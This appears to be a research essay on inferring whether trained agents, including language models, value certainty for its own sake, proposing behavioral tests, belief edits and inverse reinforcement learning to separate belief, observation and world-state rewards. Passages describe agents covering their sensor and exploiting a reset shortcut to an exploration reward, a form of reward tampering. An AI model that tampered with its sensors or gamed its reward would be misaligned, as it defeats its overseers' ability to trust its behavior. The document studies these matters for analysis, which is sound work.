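Araya-López and colleagues raised the objection to their own framework that information is always a means to an end. Frankel and Kamenica's theorem seems to support this objection. For any certainty reward with the shape the theorem requires, a critic can name a decision that would make certainty exactly that useful.

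Satsangi and colleagues sharpen Araya-López and colleagues' reply that a designer may separate gathering information from using it. They say that even if perception always serves some decision, in surveillance a human operator outside the model makes that decision, so reducing uncertainty is an end in itself for the system. For a designer, the belief reward and the ordinary reward are interchangeable, and either can be chosen for convenience. The belief reward starts from a measure of uncertainty, and the ordinary reward starts from the questions users will ask, such as how many people are in a room.

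The answer matters more for someone studying a trained agent, and it depends on which decisions the critic may bring in. If the critic may bring in any imaginable decision, "the agent wants information as a means" fits every convex certainty reward, and no behavior could count against it. The claim can be tested only if it refers to decisions the agent might actually face. A guess rewarded with 1, a ticket at a random price and a scoring rule for reported probabilities each add an action or a payoff to the environment. None of these exists behind the glass when nobody is asking for a diagnosis. In that case, a certainty agent still has a use for a test, but an agent with a world-state reward does not.

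In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) define the instrumental value of information as the reward an agent can expect if it uses its observations, minus the reward it can expect if it ignores them. They point out that the entropy of a belief is not enough to determine this value, because very different beliefs can call for the same actions. For example, if the machine agent has a world-state reward and can repair the machine for free, it should repair it whatever a test shows. The test would then have zero instrumental value, even though it would lower the entropy of the agent's belief by 0.278 bits.

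An ordinary goal can be so closely tied to certainty that the two are hard to separate, even when they aren't exactly equivalent. Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, simulated an insect looking for the source of a smell. One searcher followed infotaxis, a rule that chooses the move expected to reduce entropy the most. Reaching the source removes all remaining uncertainty, so this searcher usually got there although it had no reward for arriving. From one starting point, it took an average of 75.5 steps more than the shortest route, compared with 39.1 for a nearly optimal searcher whose goal was to reach the source. Heinonen and colleagues remark that the paths of different searchers are not always easy to tell apart by eye. If both searchers could learn the source's exact location from a distance, only the one whose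 goal was to reach it would have a reason to keep going.

Removing the useful decision from the environment works only if the agent knows the decision is gone. An agent that has always had to give a diagnosis after testing may keep testing because it expects to be asked for one. Its goal could still be an ordinary one, even though it is wrong about its situation. If it stops testing after enough experience of not being asked, that favors the ordinary goal, provided the new experience didn't also train it to stop.

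## Designing tests that separate the three kinds of reward

When two rewards predict the same behavior, an analyst has to change the situation until the predictions differ. In the machine example, a few changes are enough, such as making a test useless, making it cheaper to break the machine than to repair it, or preventing the agent from learning whether a repair worked.

### What an observer can tell from watching

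People can often see what someone else is trying to learn. In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) filmed 16 people shaking a closed box, once to work out how many coins it held and once to work out the shape of an object inside. Another 100 people watched pairs of the silent videos and judged which was which. They were right 76.2% of the time, where chance was 50%. With a harder version of the game, observers were right 65.9% of the time, and beat chance even with players who had given two wrong answers. Accuracy was 63.7% when the box held the same 20 cubes in both rounds, and also 63.7% when observers got only two sentences of explanation.

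Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, showed 110 adults recordings of people moving objects on a touchscreen. The players were trying to find out either which of two objects had more mass or whether the two attracted or repelled each other. Observers identified the goal correctly 60.1% of the time (67.2% when it concerned the force and 53.4% when it concerned mass). They did better when the player's actions had produced clear evidence about the property being investigated (66.4%) than when the evidence was poor (54.3%). They were also more likely to answer "mass" when a recording revealed little about the force. They therefore seem to have judged partly by what the player could have found out, which may differ from what the player wanted to find out.

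In nearly all of these experiments, observers knew that the person wanted to learn something and had to identify what it was. They did not have to decide whether the person wanted knowledge or a physical result, a question that Croom and colleagues leave for future work. An analyst studying a trained agent has to answer that question, and the agent may never enter a situation that reveals the answer unless someone creates one.

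### The tests and their predictions

The table gives the predictions for the three agents from the machine example. All three know their situation and are perfect planners. The belief agent earns 1 − H(b). One step of reward remains after the choice, except with the screens.

| Test | Observation agent | World-state agent | Belief agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 0.05 to test the machine after the last decision | Pays | Refuses | Pays if unsure, refuses if nearly certain |
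| Repair the machine for 0.05 or break it for free | Repairs | Repairs | Breaks |
| Pay 0.05 to cover the sensor | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Pay 0.05 for a repair that works half the time, and never learn the result | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Pay 0.05 to cancel such a repair | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Watch a screen with an unknown pattern or one with fair coin flips | No preference | No preference | Watches the pattern until it has learned it |
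| Pay 0.05 to learn about a second machine that affects no other reward | Refuses | Refuses | Pays if its reward covers that machine |

Other belief rewards lead to different predictions. For example, an agent that earns b(sound)² gets more reward the more strongly it believes that the machine is sound. It pays for the useless test but acts like the world-state agent in every other row, so an analyst who skipped that test would miss this belief reward.

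### Paying for a useless test

The useless test comes first because it requires only one extra offer. Suppose the machine is behind glass, the agent has given its diagnosis, and taking one more test reduces its reward by 0.25. The analyst can set the agent's belief beforehand by showing it free readings. At fifty-fifty, the belief agent takes the test because it gains 0.278 bits. If it is 98.5% sure of either condition, it refuses because it would gain only 0.018 bits.

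The observation agent cares about the reading itself. It expects 0.21 from the test when it is nearly sure that the machine is faulty, 0.5 at fifty-fifty, and 0.79 when it is nearly sure that the machine is sound, so it refuses only when it expects a bad reading. The world-state agent always refuses. As an agent becomes more confident that the machine is sound, the most it will give up for the test peaks in the middle for the belief agent, rises steadily for the observation agent, and stays at zero for the world-state agent. This pattern is informative even if the analyst doesn't know how strongly the agent values each reward.

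In *Paying for confidence*, Eliaz and Schotter (2010) ran a test like this with people. They hid $20 in box A or box B. In one condition the prize was certainly in A, and in the other it was in A with probability 0.6, so A was the better choice either way. People could pay 50 cents to learn which condition they were in.

| When people got the offer | How many paid |
|---|---|
| Before choosing a box | 18 of 23 (78%) |
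| Before choosing, but after stating what they would choose in each condition | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| After choosing a box | 1 of 21 (5%) |

People still paid after stating their plans, so they probably hadn't just failed to think ahead. They were less willing to pay after choosing, which suggests that the information's value to them depended on when they got it. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people want to feel confident when they decide. An agent with this goal would refuse any test offered after its last decision and could appear to have no belief reward, so an analyst should make the offer at all three points.

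The analyst should also leave enough time between the choice and the outcome for certainty to be worth something. People in this experiment received their payment right after choosing. In a follow-up with a delay before the outcome, more people paid, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Acting on the machine and its sensor

If repairing and breaking the machine are equally easy, the belief agent has no preference between them. A small penalty on one action makes its choice predictable. The belief agent should break the machine when repairing carries a penalty of 0.05 and repair it when breaking carries that penalty, while the other two agents should repair it in both cases. The working and broken states must also last equally long, since the belief agent favors whichever is more stable.

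Covering the sensor identifies the observation agent. The agent should have to give something up to cover it, because a world-state agent that has no further use for the sensor might otherwise cover it by chance. Counting how often an agent tampers can still mislead. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) trained agents on rewards for exploration and, in one condition, added a reset action that offered a shortcut to the reward. All 20 training runs solved the task without the reset action, but only 4 of 20 did with it. Late in training, the agents used the reset action on just 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice. The paper therefore relies mainly on the fall in performance as evidence, and an analyst should likewise compare what the agent achieves with and without the shortcut. Because these agents trained with the shortcut available, the result shows what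 their reward encouraged. An agent that first encounters a shortcut after training may behave differently.

To tell whether an agent cares about the machine or about evidence, the analyst can offer a repair that might fail and whose result the agent will never see. If the repair were sure to work, the agent would be certain of the result without looking. Suppose the agent knows that the machine is faulty, the sensor is permanently gone, and a repair would succeed half the time. The repair raises the world-state agent's expected reward from 0 to 0.5. It lowers the belief agent's reward from 1 to 0, because the agent goes from certainty to complete ignorance. It doesn't affect the observation agent's reward, because that agent will see no more readings either way. If the analyst offers to make the repair in one episode and to cancel it in another, each in exchange for a small amount of reward,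 only the world-state agent will accept the repair and only the belief agent will accept the cancellation.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula that can help choose among such tests. It selects the starting state from which the agent's behavior should most reduce the analyst's uncertainty about the reward. If the three agents in the table are equally likely and behave exactly as predicted there, selling the repair gives the analyst 0.92 bits of information, because it can only separate the world-state agent from the other two. Selling the repair in one episode and offering to cancel it in another gives 1.58 bits, enough to identify all three agents.

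### Novelty and irrelevant facts

An agent that explores may want information, or it may be drawn to whatever is new or unpredictable. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, separated these motives in 57 people. Participants moved through a network of pictures to find goals worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. One action led to a region of 50 pictures that appeared at random. Someone seeking information should lose interest in this region after learning that it is random, but someone seeking novelty or surprise should keep going back.

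People kept going back to the random region. Those who had found only the 2-franc goal searched for about as long in the last round as in the second, but they had a financial reason to keep looking. Some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring the region, which is more telling because they could not earn more by doing so. A model that rewarded rarely seen pictures fitted most people best, followed by one that rewarded information gain. Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that their model has about 30 parameters and may summarize the behavior well without describing how people decide.

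An analyst can test an artificial agent with three screens: one shows a fixed pattern that the agent doesn't know yet, one shows fair coin flips, and one shows pictures picked at random from thousands. An agent that seeks information ignores both random screens if it already knows that they are random. An agent that seeks surprise keeps watching both. An agent that seeks novelty soon stops watching the coin flips but watches the pictures for longer.

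The last row of the table shows whether an agent with a belief reward wants to be certain about one machine, about everything it can observe, or only about things that once mattered for its reward. Tang and colleagues provide a way to find irrelevant facts in more realistic tasks. In their planning tasks with a simulated operator, a solver calculates how much each hidden fact could change the best decision. The analyst can then offer facts that sound important but would leave the decision unchanged.

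Which irrelevant facts an agent chooses to learn can also show which beliefs it values. One experiment gave 257 people pairs of lotteries. They would receive both prizes whatever they did, but they could look at one prize in advance. One lottery had a wider spread of prizes, and the average prizes varied independently of the spread. People who wanted to reduce their uncertainty about the total should have looked at the wider lottery, and those who wanted to look forward to a good prize should have chosen the one with the higher average. Of the participants, 49% responded to both, 17% only to the spread and 18% only to the average. When the lotteries involved losses, people also tended to look at the one with the better average.

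This preference for the wider lottery doesn't fit an entropy reward. Each lottery had five equally likely prizes, so looking at either one removed the same entropy, log₂ 5 (about 2.3 bits). People who favored the wider lottery cared how far apart the prizes were, which entropy doesn't measure. Eliaz and Schotter found a similar pattern with three equally likely conditions. People could ask whether the best, middle or worst one held, and each question removed 0.92 bits. Most of those who paid preferred to ask about the worst rather than the best. Offering an agent questions that remove equal entropy is therefore a simple way to check whether it cares about something other than entropy.

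### Varying the accuracy of the test

If an agent pays for useless tests, the analyst next finds the shape of its reward by offering one test at a time, varying its accuracy, and recording the highest price the agent will pay. The table is for an agent that starts at fifty-fifty, cannot test again, and will pay up to 0.30 for a perfect test.

| Accuracy | Entropy reward: gain in bits | Top-probability reward: gain | Entropy reward: highest price | Top-probability reward: highest price |
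|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The weight the agent places on certainty multiplies every value in a column equally, so the analyst can compare the ratios between tests without knowing it. A test with 60% accuracy is worth 20% as much as a perfect one under the top-probability reward, but only 3% as much under the entropy reward. An agent with a threshold, like the museum guard who needs a probability above 0.8, places no value on the two weaker tests.

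Starting from a belief of 0.8 gives an even clearer comparison, because another test with 80% accuracy is then worth 0.18 bits under the entropy reward and nothing under the top-probability reward.

Entropy is harder to distinguish from the quadratic measure of uncertainty, under which the same agent would give up 0.01 for a test with 60% accuracy and 0.11 for one with 80%. The two measures differ more when the agent is nearly certain. If it is already 98.5% sure, a perfect test is worth 11% of what it would be worth at fifty-fifty under entropy, 6% under the quadratic measure and 3% under top probability.

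If the amounts an agent gives up for information fit the top-probability reward, the agent could have that reward, or it could still expect someone to ask for a diagnosis. Amounts that fit entropy are harder to explain by this expectation, because needing to make a single guess would not make information valuable in those proportions.

In *Experience matters*, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) used a computer to search for questions on which such measures disagree most. In one of their tasks, 70% of plankton belonged to species A and the rest to species B. The first feature had a form that appeared in 24% of species B and never in A. The second had a form that appeared in 57% of species A and never in B. Looking at the first feature raises the chance of naming the species correctly by 7.2 percentage points and removes 0.135 bits of entropy. Looking at the second removes 0.280 bits but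 doesn't raise the chance of naming the species correctly.

Students who had learned these frequencies from examples mostly chose features as the top-probability measure predicts. This was also the best way to do their task, which was to name the species, so the result doesn't show that they valued certainty for itself. They chose differently when they read the probabilities as statistics. An analyst who describes a sensor's accuracy to a language model should therefore also try letting the model learn that accuracy from experience.

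### Controlling later choices

An agent's choices among tests alone can't always reveal which condition it hopes for. The method in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (Salonia, 2025) reveals more by letting people choose both what they will learn and what they will be able to do afterward.

Salonia's example is an investor who enjoys believing that the market is doing well. After vaguely good news, the investor will become too confident and invest too much. An investor who foresees this may want to check the portfolio only if an adviser has already fixed the investment strategy. Someone with accurate beliefs and an ordinary goal has no reason to give up options like this. Salonia proves that a person's choices, if they satisfy certain conditions, reveal their initial beliefs, what they want to happen, what they want to believe, and how those wishes distort their reading of evidence.

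In the machine example, the analyst could offer the agent two options. In one, the agent runs a test and then decides whether to repair the machine. In the other, it runs the same test but must follow a fixed rule, repairing only after a "faulty" reading. If the agent gives up some reward to get the fixed rule, it may expect that it would otherwise misread the result in a direction it likes. A refusal is less informative, because an agent that processes evidence correctly doesn't need the rule, even if it has a belief reward, and an agent that distorts evidence without knowing it won't see that it needs the rule.

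### Ruling out other explanations

An agent may treat a useless test as useful if it doesn't know that its last decision has passed. The analyst can tell the agent that it has no decisions left, ask what it will do after each possible result, and repeat the reminder next to the offer of the test. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much reminders can matter. In the paper's game, a language model can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make success impossible. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 often read such records, as if they wanted to know the contents more than they wanted to win.

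One extra sentence in the rules removed a third to a half of these harmful readings, and a reminder on every record removed most of them. The reminders didn't make the contents less interesting, so the models had probably failed to apply the rule rather than given up success to satisfy their curiosity. They also played perfectly when reading did no harm. No reminder helped a fourth model, GPT-4o-mini.

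To detect habits carried over from training, the analyst can offer a sensor that the agent knows to be right half the time. An agent that values certainty should give up nothing to use it, whereas an agent that tests out of habit may still give something up. The analyst can also offer a sensor that is right only 20% of the time. Once the agent reverses its readings, they are as informative as the usual sensor's, so an agent that values certainty should give up as much for this sensor as for the usual one.

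An agent that refuses a test may be unable to use it rather than uninterested in the result. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) places the full solution to a task where the agent can discover it, then measures separately whether the agent finds the solution and whether it acts on it. *From Search to Decision* (2026) distinguishes more finely between recognizing uncertainty, deciding to look something up and judging whether looking is worthwhile. An agent that is bad at any of these could refuse a test that would satisfy its goal. The analyst should therefore also offer a test that would clearly help the agent earn its ordinary reward. If the agent refuses that too, its refusal of a test that doesn't help it earn that reward is not evidence about its goals.

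In some environments, an agent's choices can't reveal whether it has a belief reward. In systems that follow linear equations with normally distributed noise, each reading may narrow the agent's belief by the same amount whatever the agent does. Valuing information then gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that the information gained depends on the action again if the sensor is noisier in some states than in others and the agent can influence which state it is in. Before running a test, the analyst should calculate whether the candidate rewards would lead to different choices.

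Testing language models poses another problem because some tend to pick whichever option comes first. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that this often expresses indifference. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over both orders, so that always picking the first option counted as a fifty-fifty preference, they could predict its other choices better. The analyst should therefore present "repair" and "break" in both orders. If an agent always picks the first option when the prices are equal, it is behaving as the belief agent might.

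### Editing the agent's belief

All of these tests change the agent's situation, but recent work makes it possible to change an agent's beliefs without changing the world. Every agent acts on its beliefs, so a change in behavior after such an edit does not by itself show that the agent has a belief reward. The analyst has to compare two kinds of edit.

One edit changes the agent from certain that the machine is faulty to equally certain that it is sound. If a repair subtracts 0.05 from its reward, a world-state agent that was about to make one should stop. The belief agent should do nothing before or after the edit, because it is already certain. In the other test, the machine is behind glass, and the edit takes the agent from certainty to fifty-fifty. The world-state agent should still do nothing, and the belief agent should start running tests. The observation agent responds to the first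 edit as the world-state agent does, but when the machine is behind glass, it gives up 0.05 of reward to run a test whether it is certain that the machine is sound or fifty-fifty.

The simplest way to change a language model's belief is to tell it something. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) added a description of the true state to the agent's record of its actions and observations. Agents that had overlooked evidence then held more accurate beliefs, and their success rates rose markedly. But the description is also a new observation, and the agent may treat it as a hint about what to do.

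Editing the network's internal activity avoids this. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned to track two interacting agents. The researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief it would have held after a different sequence of events, then compared its predictions with those Bayes' rule gives for the edited belief. They also made an edit that should have no effect and compared the results with those for an unrelated sequence. An edit this specific could change an agent's belief about the machine without changing its belief about the price of a test.

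An edit might also push the agent toward an action directly rather than through its belief. This problem arises in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) because a language model's representation of a belief overlaps with its representation of the next word. The experiments therefore also steer the model in a direction that changes the belief but leaves the next-word prediction the same. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) requires that a supposed internal state predict how the network moves between states on new data, and that editing it have the effects specific to that state.

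Edits to an agent's internal state can influence long stretches of its behavior. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) edited the internal plans of an agent in a box-pushing game, steering it onto longer routes for whole episodes. As a control, the researchers made edits of similar size in random directions. They edited plans rather than beliefs, but the same approach could keep an agent uncertain long enough to see whether it gives up other rewards to get information.

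The most relevant work on certainty studies a model's confidence in its answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that changing a model's internal confidence changes how often it declines to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) separated two internal signals in Google's Gemma 4, one tied to the model's stated confidence and the other to whether its answer is likely to be correct. Changing either signal affected whether the model answered, so an analyst has to choose which one to treat as the belief, or test both. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure is using its confidence to make a decision, as an agent with an ordinary reward would. Neither experiment gave the model a chance to give something up for certainty it couldn't use.

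An edit to an agent's belief is hard to interpret when it doesn't change the agent's behavior. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers could read relevant information from the network's activity even when the agent acted badly. Editing the agent's written reasoning strongly changed which actions it preferred, but editing an internal signal that predicted how decisive it was had much less effect. So if editing a belief doesn't change how much an agent gives up to run tests, the agent may not value certainty, or the edit may have missed the representation that guides its actions.

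Suppose the edits work, and an agent with no use for a test buys one whenever an edit makes it unsure, stops when an edit makes it certain, and ignores a sensor that is right half the time. This would show that the agent's own uncertainty causes it to buy tests, which rules out a world-state reward and a habit of testing whenever a sensor is present. But the agent could still have learned a simple rule to run a test when unsure. The analyst can check this by offering a route to certainty that the agent never used in training, such as an unfamiliar sensor or a switch that breaks the machine. An agent that wants to be certain should take the new route if it is cheaper, while an agent that follows the rule should keep buying the familiar test.

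## Fitting belief rewards to observed behavior

Bayesian inverse planning can use an agent's choices to accept or refuse tests to estimate the probability of each candidate goal. A belief reward can be one of the candidates, although none of the studies discussed here has used the method to infer a reward like 1 − H(b) from a trained agent.

### The procedure

1. Choose the candidate rewards and give each a prior probability. Each candidate also needs a prior over its unknown numbers, such as its weight on certainty. If the agent's training rewarded confidence, certainty rewards deserve a higher prior.
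2. Model how the agent forms beliefs. The simplest model applies Bayes' rule to the readings the agent has seen.
3. Solve the belief MDP for each candidate. This gives Q(b, a), the value of taking action a at belief b and acting as well as possible afterward.
4. Turn these values into action probabilities with a softmax, a formula that makes better actions more likely without making them certain.
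5. Calculate each candidate's marginal likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the whole record, averaged over its unknown numbers.
6. Use the fitted candidates to predict choices in environments that played no part in the fitting.

The softmax formula is

Pr(a | b) = exp(β Q(b, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(b, a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions. The sharpness β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At zero it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always takes the best action. Bayes' rule then combines each candidate's marginal likelihood with its prior.

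### Nine purchases in ten trials

Suppose the machine is behind glass, the agent's belief is fifty-fifty, and nobody will ask for a diagnosis. In each of ten trials with a new machine, the agent can run one test for a penalty of 0.05, and it does so nine times.

An agent that earns one unit of reward per bit of certainty gains 0.278 from the test, or 0.228 after the penalty. With a sharpness of 10, it chooses the test with probability 1/(1 + e^−2.28), or 0.91. The world-state agent loses 0.05 by testing and gains nothing, so it chooses the test with probability 0.38. The record has probability 0.91⁹ × 0.09, or about 0.039, under the certainty reward and about 0.0001 under the world-state reward, a ratio of about 400 to 1. An analyst who had given the certainty reward a prior of 1% and the world-state reward 99% would now give the certainty reward a probability of 80%.

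This ratio depends on assuming that both agents have a sharpness of 10. If the analyst lets the sharpness vary, the world-state reward fits best with a sharpness of zero. The agent then chooses at random, which produces the record with a probability of about 0.001, and the ratio falls to 40 to 1. It is better to measure the sharpness on choices that involve no information. For example, an agent with a sharpness of 10 should accept a pointless loss of 0.05 about 38% of the time.

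The weight on certainty is also unknown. A weight of 0.5 with a sharpness of about 26 predicts the same 0.91 probability of buying as a weight of 1 with a sharpness of 10, so more trials at the same price cannot distinguish them. Raising the price to 0.20 can, because the agent with the higher weight would then buy 69% of the time and the other 17%. If the analyst keeps the sharpness at 10 and treats weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 as equally likely, the marginal likelihood of the certainty reward is 0.012, about 120 times that of the world-state reward. Averaging over the weights lowers this ratio because some of them predict the record badly, so extra adjustable parameters help a candidate only if their values predict the record well.

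An observation reward that puts the same five weights on a "sound" reading fits almost as well, with a marginal likelihood also of about 0.012. At fifty-fifty, both rewards give an agent reason to buy the test, so ten purchases cannot show which reward it has.

An ordinary reward explains the behavior exactly as well as the certainty reward if the agent expects someone to ask about the machine's condition later and to reward a correct answer with about 0.93. The test raises the agent's chance of answering correctly from 0.5 to 0.8, so it is worth 0.3 times that reward, or 0.278. This agent buys the test with the same probability as the certainty agent in every trial, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many trials the analyst runs. The analyst can tell the two apart only by changing the environment. The table gives each agent's probability of buying the test at a sharpness of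 10.

| Situation | Earns 1 per bit of certainty | Earns 0.5 for a "sound" reading | World-state reward | Expects a question worth 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty-fifty, as in the ten trials | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 80% sure of "sound" | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 98.5% sure of "faulty" | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Fifty-fifty, and the agent has learned that no question will follow | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

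If the agent buys eight tests in ten trials when it is 80% sure, the certainty reward becomes about 42 times as likely as the expected question. That result would not rule out every ordinary reward, because an agent that expects to be scored on the logarithm of a probability it reports values tests exactly as the certainty agent does. The last row distinguishes the certainty agent from both alternatives.

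The new situations also serve as the check in step 6. The analyst should predict the agent's behavior in them using the weights and sharpness already fitted to the ten trials. If every candidate predicts that behavior poorly, the list is probably missing the true reward or the way the agent forms beliefs.

### What existing methods can represent

Most published methods for agents with hidden information follow some of these steps but search only for rewards on states and actions. Choi and Kim look for a reward under which the agent's known policy does at least as well as policies that differ from it slightly. These conditions are linear in the reward, so a standard optimizer can solve them. Many rewards satisfy them, and Choi and Kim favor those with few nonzero entries. In the Tiger problem, their method therefore assigned listening a reward of 0, although the true reward was −1.

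Choi and Kim also use Tiger to show why comparing rewards number by number is misleading. One of their example reward functions gives the agent 3.05 for listening, and it is closer to the true reward by ordinary distance than another that produces exactly the right policy. An analyst should therefore compare candidate rewards by the behavior they predict.

Inverse rational control also allows for an agent that misunderstands its environment. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal looking for food in two boxes, with colors that hinted unreliably at whether each box was full. The animal had mistaken assumptions about how often food appeared and disappeared. From its observations and actions, they recovered both these assumptions and its reward penalties for traveling and opening a box. They divided the animal's belief into bins and solved an ordinary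 decision problem over the bins. The animal's reward still depended on states and actions, but an analyst could add a belief reward by giving each bin its own value.

Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the approach to continuous movement. They trained a neural network to act well for a range of possible rewards and assumptions, then searched that range for the best match to an agent's behavior. They write the reward as R(b, a), which allows any function of the belief. In their task, however, the reward depended on a fact about the world, namely whether the agent stopped close enough to a firefly that had flashed briefly.

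The closest template for the full procedure is *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020), which models medical decision-making with an agent that chooses tests before a deadline and then commits to a diagnosis. The candidates include an optimal planner, a planner that looks one step ahead, and an "infomax" agent that chooses tests by how much they reduce entropy. Jarrett and van der Schaar use a softmax and calculate a joint probability for the type of agent, its preferences and the softmax's sharpness. However, infomax is a rule for choosing tests, and the agent still ends by making a diagnosis. They also don't try to identify an infomax agent from its behavior in any of their examples.

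In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) include the ρ-POMDP in their general framework and apply a nonlinear belief reward to real data on when doctors ordered brain scans for 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study. The reward subtracts 1 for each scan and adds 2.5 once the belief in any one diagnosis passes 90%, much like the museum guard's threshold. But they chose this reward themselves and inferred how the doctors' beliefs and decisions departed from the ideal.

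One quantity their method can fit is close to a belief reward. It is a penalty that depends on how the agent's possible next beliefs compare with a baseline distribution. With the uniform baseline they used, the penalty is smallest when the next belief is hardest to predict. This is mathematically the same as the maximum occupancy principle's reward for unpredictable beliefs. Their method recovered the size of this penalty from simulated agents, so a belief-dependent term can be inferred from behavior, at least when the rest of the reward is known.

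Economists instead use revealed-preference tests, which build on work by Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, to check whether any combination of a utility and a cost of information could explain an agent's choices across several decision problems. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021) expresses the test as a set of inequalities. If no utility and cost satisfy them, the agent is not weighing information against its cost in the way the theory assumes. If some do, the test gives a set of possible utilities and costs rather than a single pair. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) applies the approach to groups of YouTube users, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) extends it to agents that decide when to stop searching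 or testing.

This test can account for a taste for certainty as a lower cost of information, so it cannot distinguish the two. In its basic form, it would also miss the agent's useless test, because the analyst sees only the true state and the agent's final action. A test result that never changes that action doesn't affect the data.

| Method | Does it allow a nonlinear belief reward? | Where was it tried? |
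|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim | No | Five standard planning problems |
| Wu and colleagues | Not as published, but the solver could take one | Simulated foraging |
| Daptardar and colleagues | In the notation, but not in the tasks | Simulated pursuit of fireflies |
| Jarrett and van der Schaar | As a rule for choosing tests | Simulated diagnosis |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Yes, if the analyst specifies it | Simulated diagnosis and records of 1,737 patients |
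| Revealed-preference tests | Only as part of the cost of information | Image classifiers, YouTube comments and language models |

Epistemic plan recognition, which Shvo and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the only one of these approaches designed for goals about knowledge. It comes from symbolic planning, where logical statements describe the world and what each agent knows about it. A candidate goal can be "know whether the machine is sound", which is like a belief reward that is 1 at certainty and 0 otherwise. An agent whose sensor is right 80% of the time never reaches certainty, so the goal would need a probability threshold to describe the machine agent.

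### Language models

Recent work has begun to apply IRL to language models, but not to their beliefs. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared the responses of an ordinary model with those of a version trained to be less toxic. They treated each response as a single action and assumed its reward was a weighted sum of numerical features of the text. They then used pairs of responses to the same prompt to infer a probability distribution over the weights.

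Such a reward depends only on what the model writes. Applying the same approach to a certainty goal would require a record of the model's choices to search, ask a question or use a tool, along with what the model gave up by making each one and an estimate of what it believed at the time.

Bou and colleagues add their data in rounds and take a narrowing distribution as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous. But the narrowing doesn't show that the candidate rewards include the right kind. With their preference formula and bell-curve approximation, a new comparison never widens the fitted distribution, provided the fit is exact. The distribution would therefore narrow even if no weighted sum of their features described the model's goal.

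In a final, more demanding check, they train the original model on the inferred reward and see whether it changes in the same way as a model trained on the true reward. An analyst who suspects a certainty goal could similarly train a new agent on the fitted ρ and compare it with the original in new environments.

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) applies the revealed-preference test to language models, both alone and as parts of agents. It motivates this partly by comparing a transformer's attention mechanism with an economic agent's choice of what to pay attention to. That comparison doesn't show that a model gives anything up for information, so the evidence has to come from the model's choices.

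### Mistaking a wrong belief for a strange reward

The agent that expects a question has an ordinary goal but is wrong about its situation. If the analyst assumes that the agent understands its situation, its purchases will seem to show that it wants certainty.

Jarrett and colleagues demonstrated this kind of confusion with two simulated doctors. One overestimated how much each test revealed, and the other read the tests correctly but settled for less evidence. Both tended to diagnose a disease after two positive tests, when an unbiased doctor would have waited for three. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a right one. Ordinary Bayesian IRL, which assumes accurate beliefs, estimated this ratio at 2.7 for one doctor and 2.6 for the other, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3. It therefore interpreted both faults as a smaller relative penalty for wrong diagnoses.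 A model with separate parameters for the two faults could tell the doctors apart, but the researchers had given it the true reward.

The problem is harder when the reward is also unknown. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) inferred an agent's reward and its model of the environment together. They point out that an agent may choose an action because the result is valuable or because the agent is too optimistic about what will happen. They use a prior that favors agents with accurate models, which they say solves the problem only to some extent. The prior would also bias the inference away from the right answer if the agent's model were badly wrong.

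A better remedy is to measure the agent's beliefs separately from its goal. To test whether the machine agent expects a question, the analyst could offer it a small reward for giving up the right to answer one. A certainty agent should accept any amount. An agent that expects a question worth 0.93 should want at least 0.46, because it could earn that much on average by guessing without a test. For other beliefs, the analyst can ask for predictions and score them, or use the probes and edits described earlier. The analyst can then fit the rewards using the measured beliefs instead of those Bayes' rule would give.

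### Mistaking a planning horizon for curiosity

An agent's planning horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, also affects how much information it gathers. In the diagnosis task, an agent that wants only to be right stops at a lead of two if it plans well. If it looks only one step ahead, it stops after a single reading, because one more test cannot improve its diagnosis.
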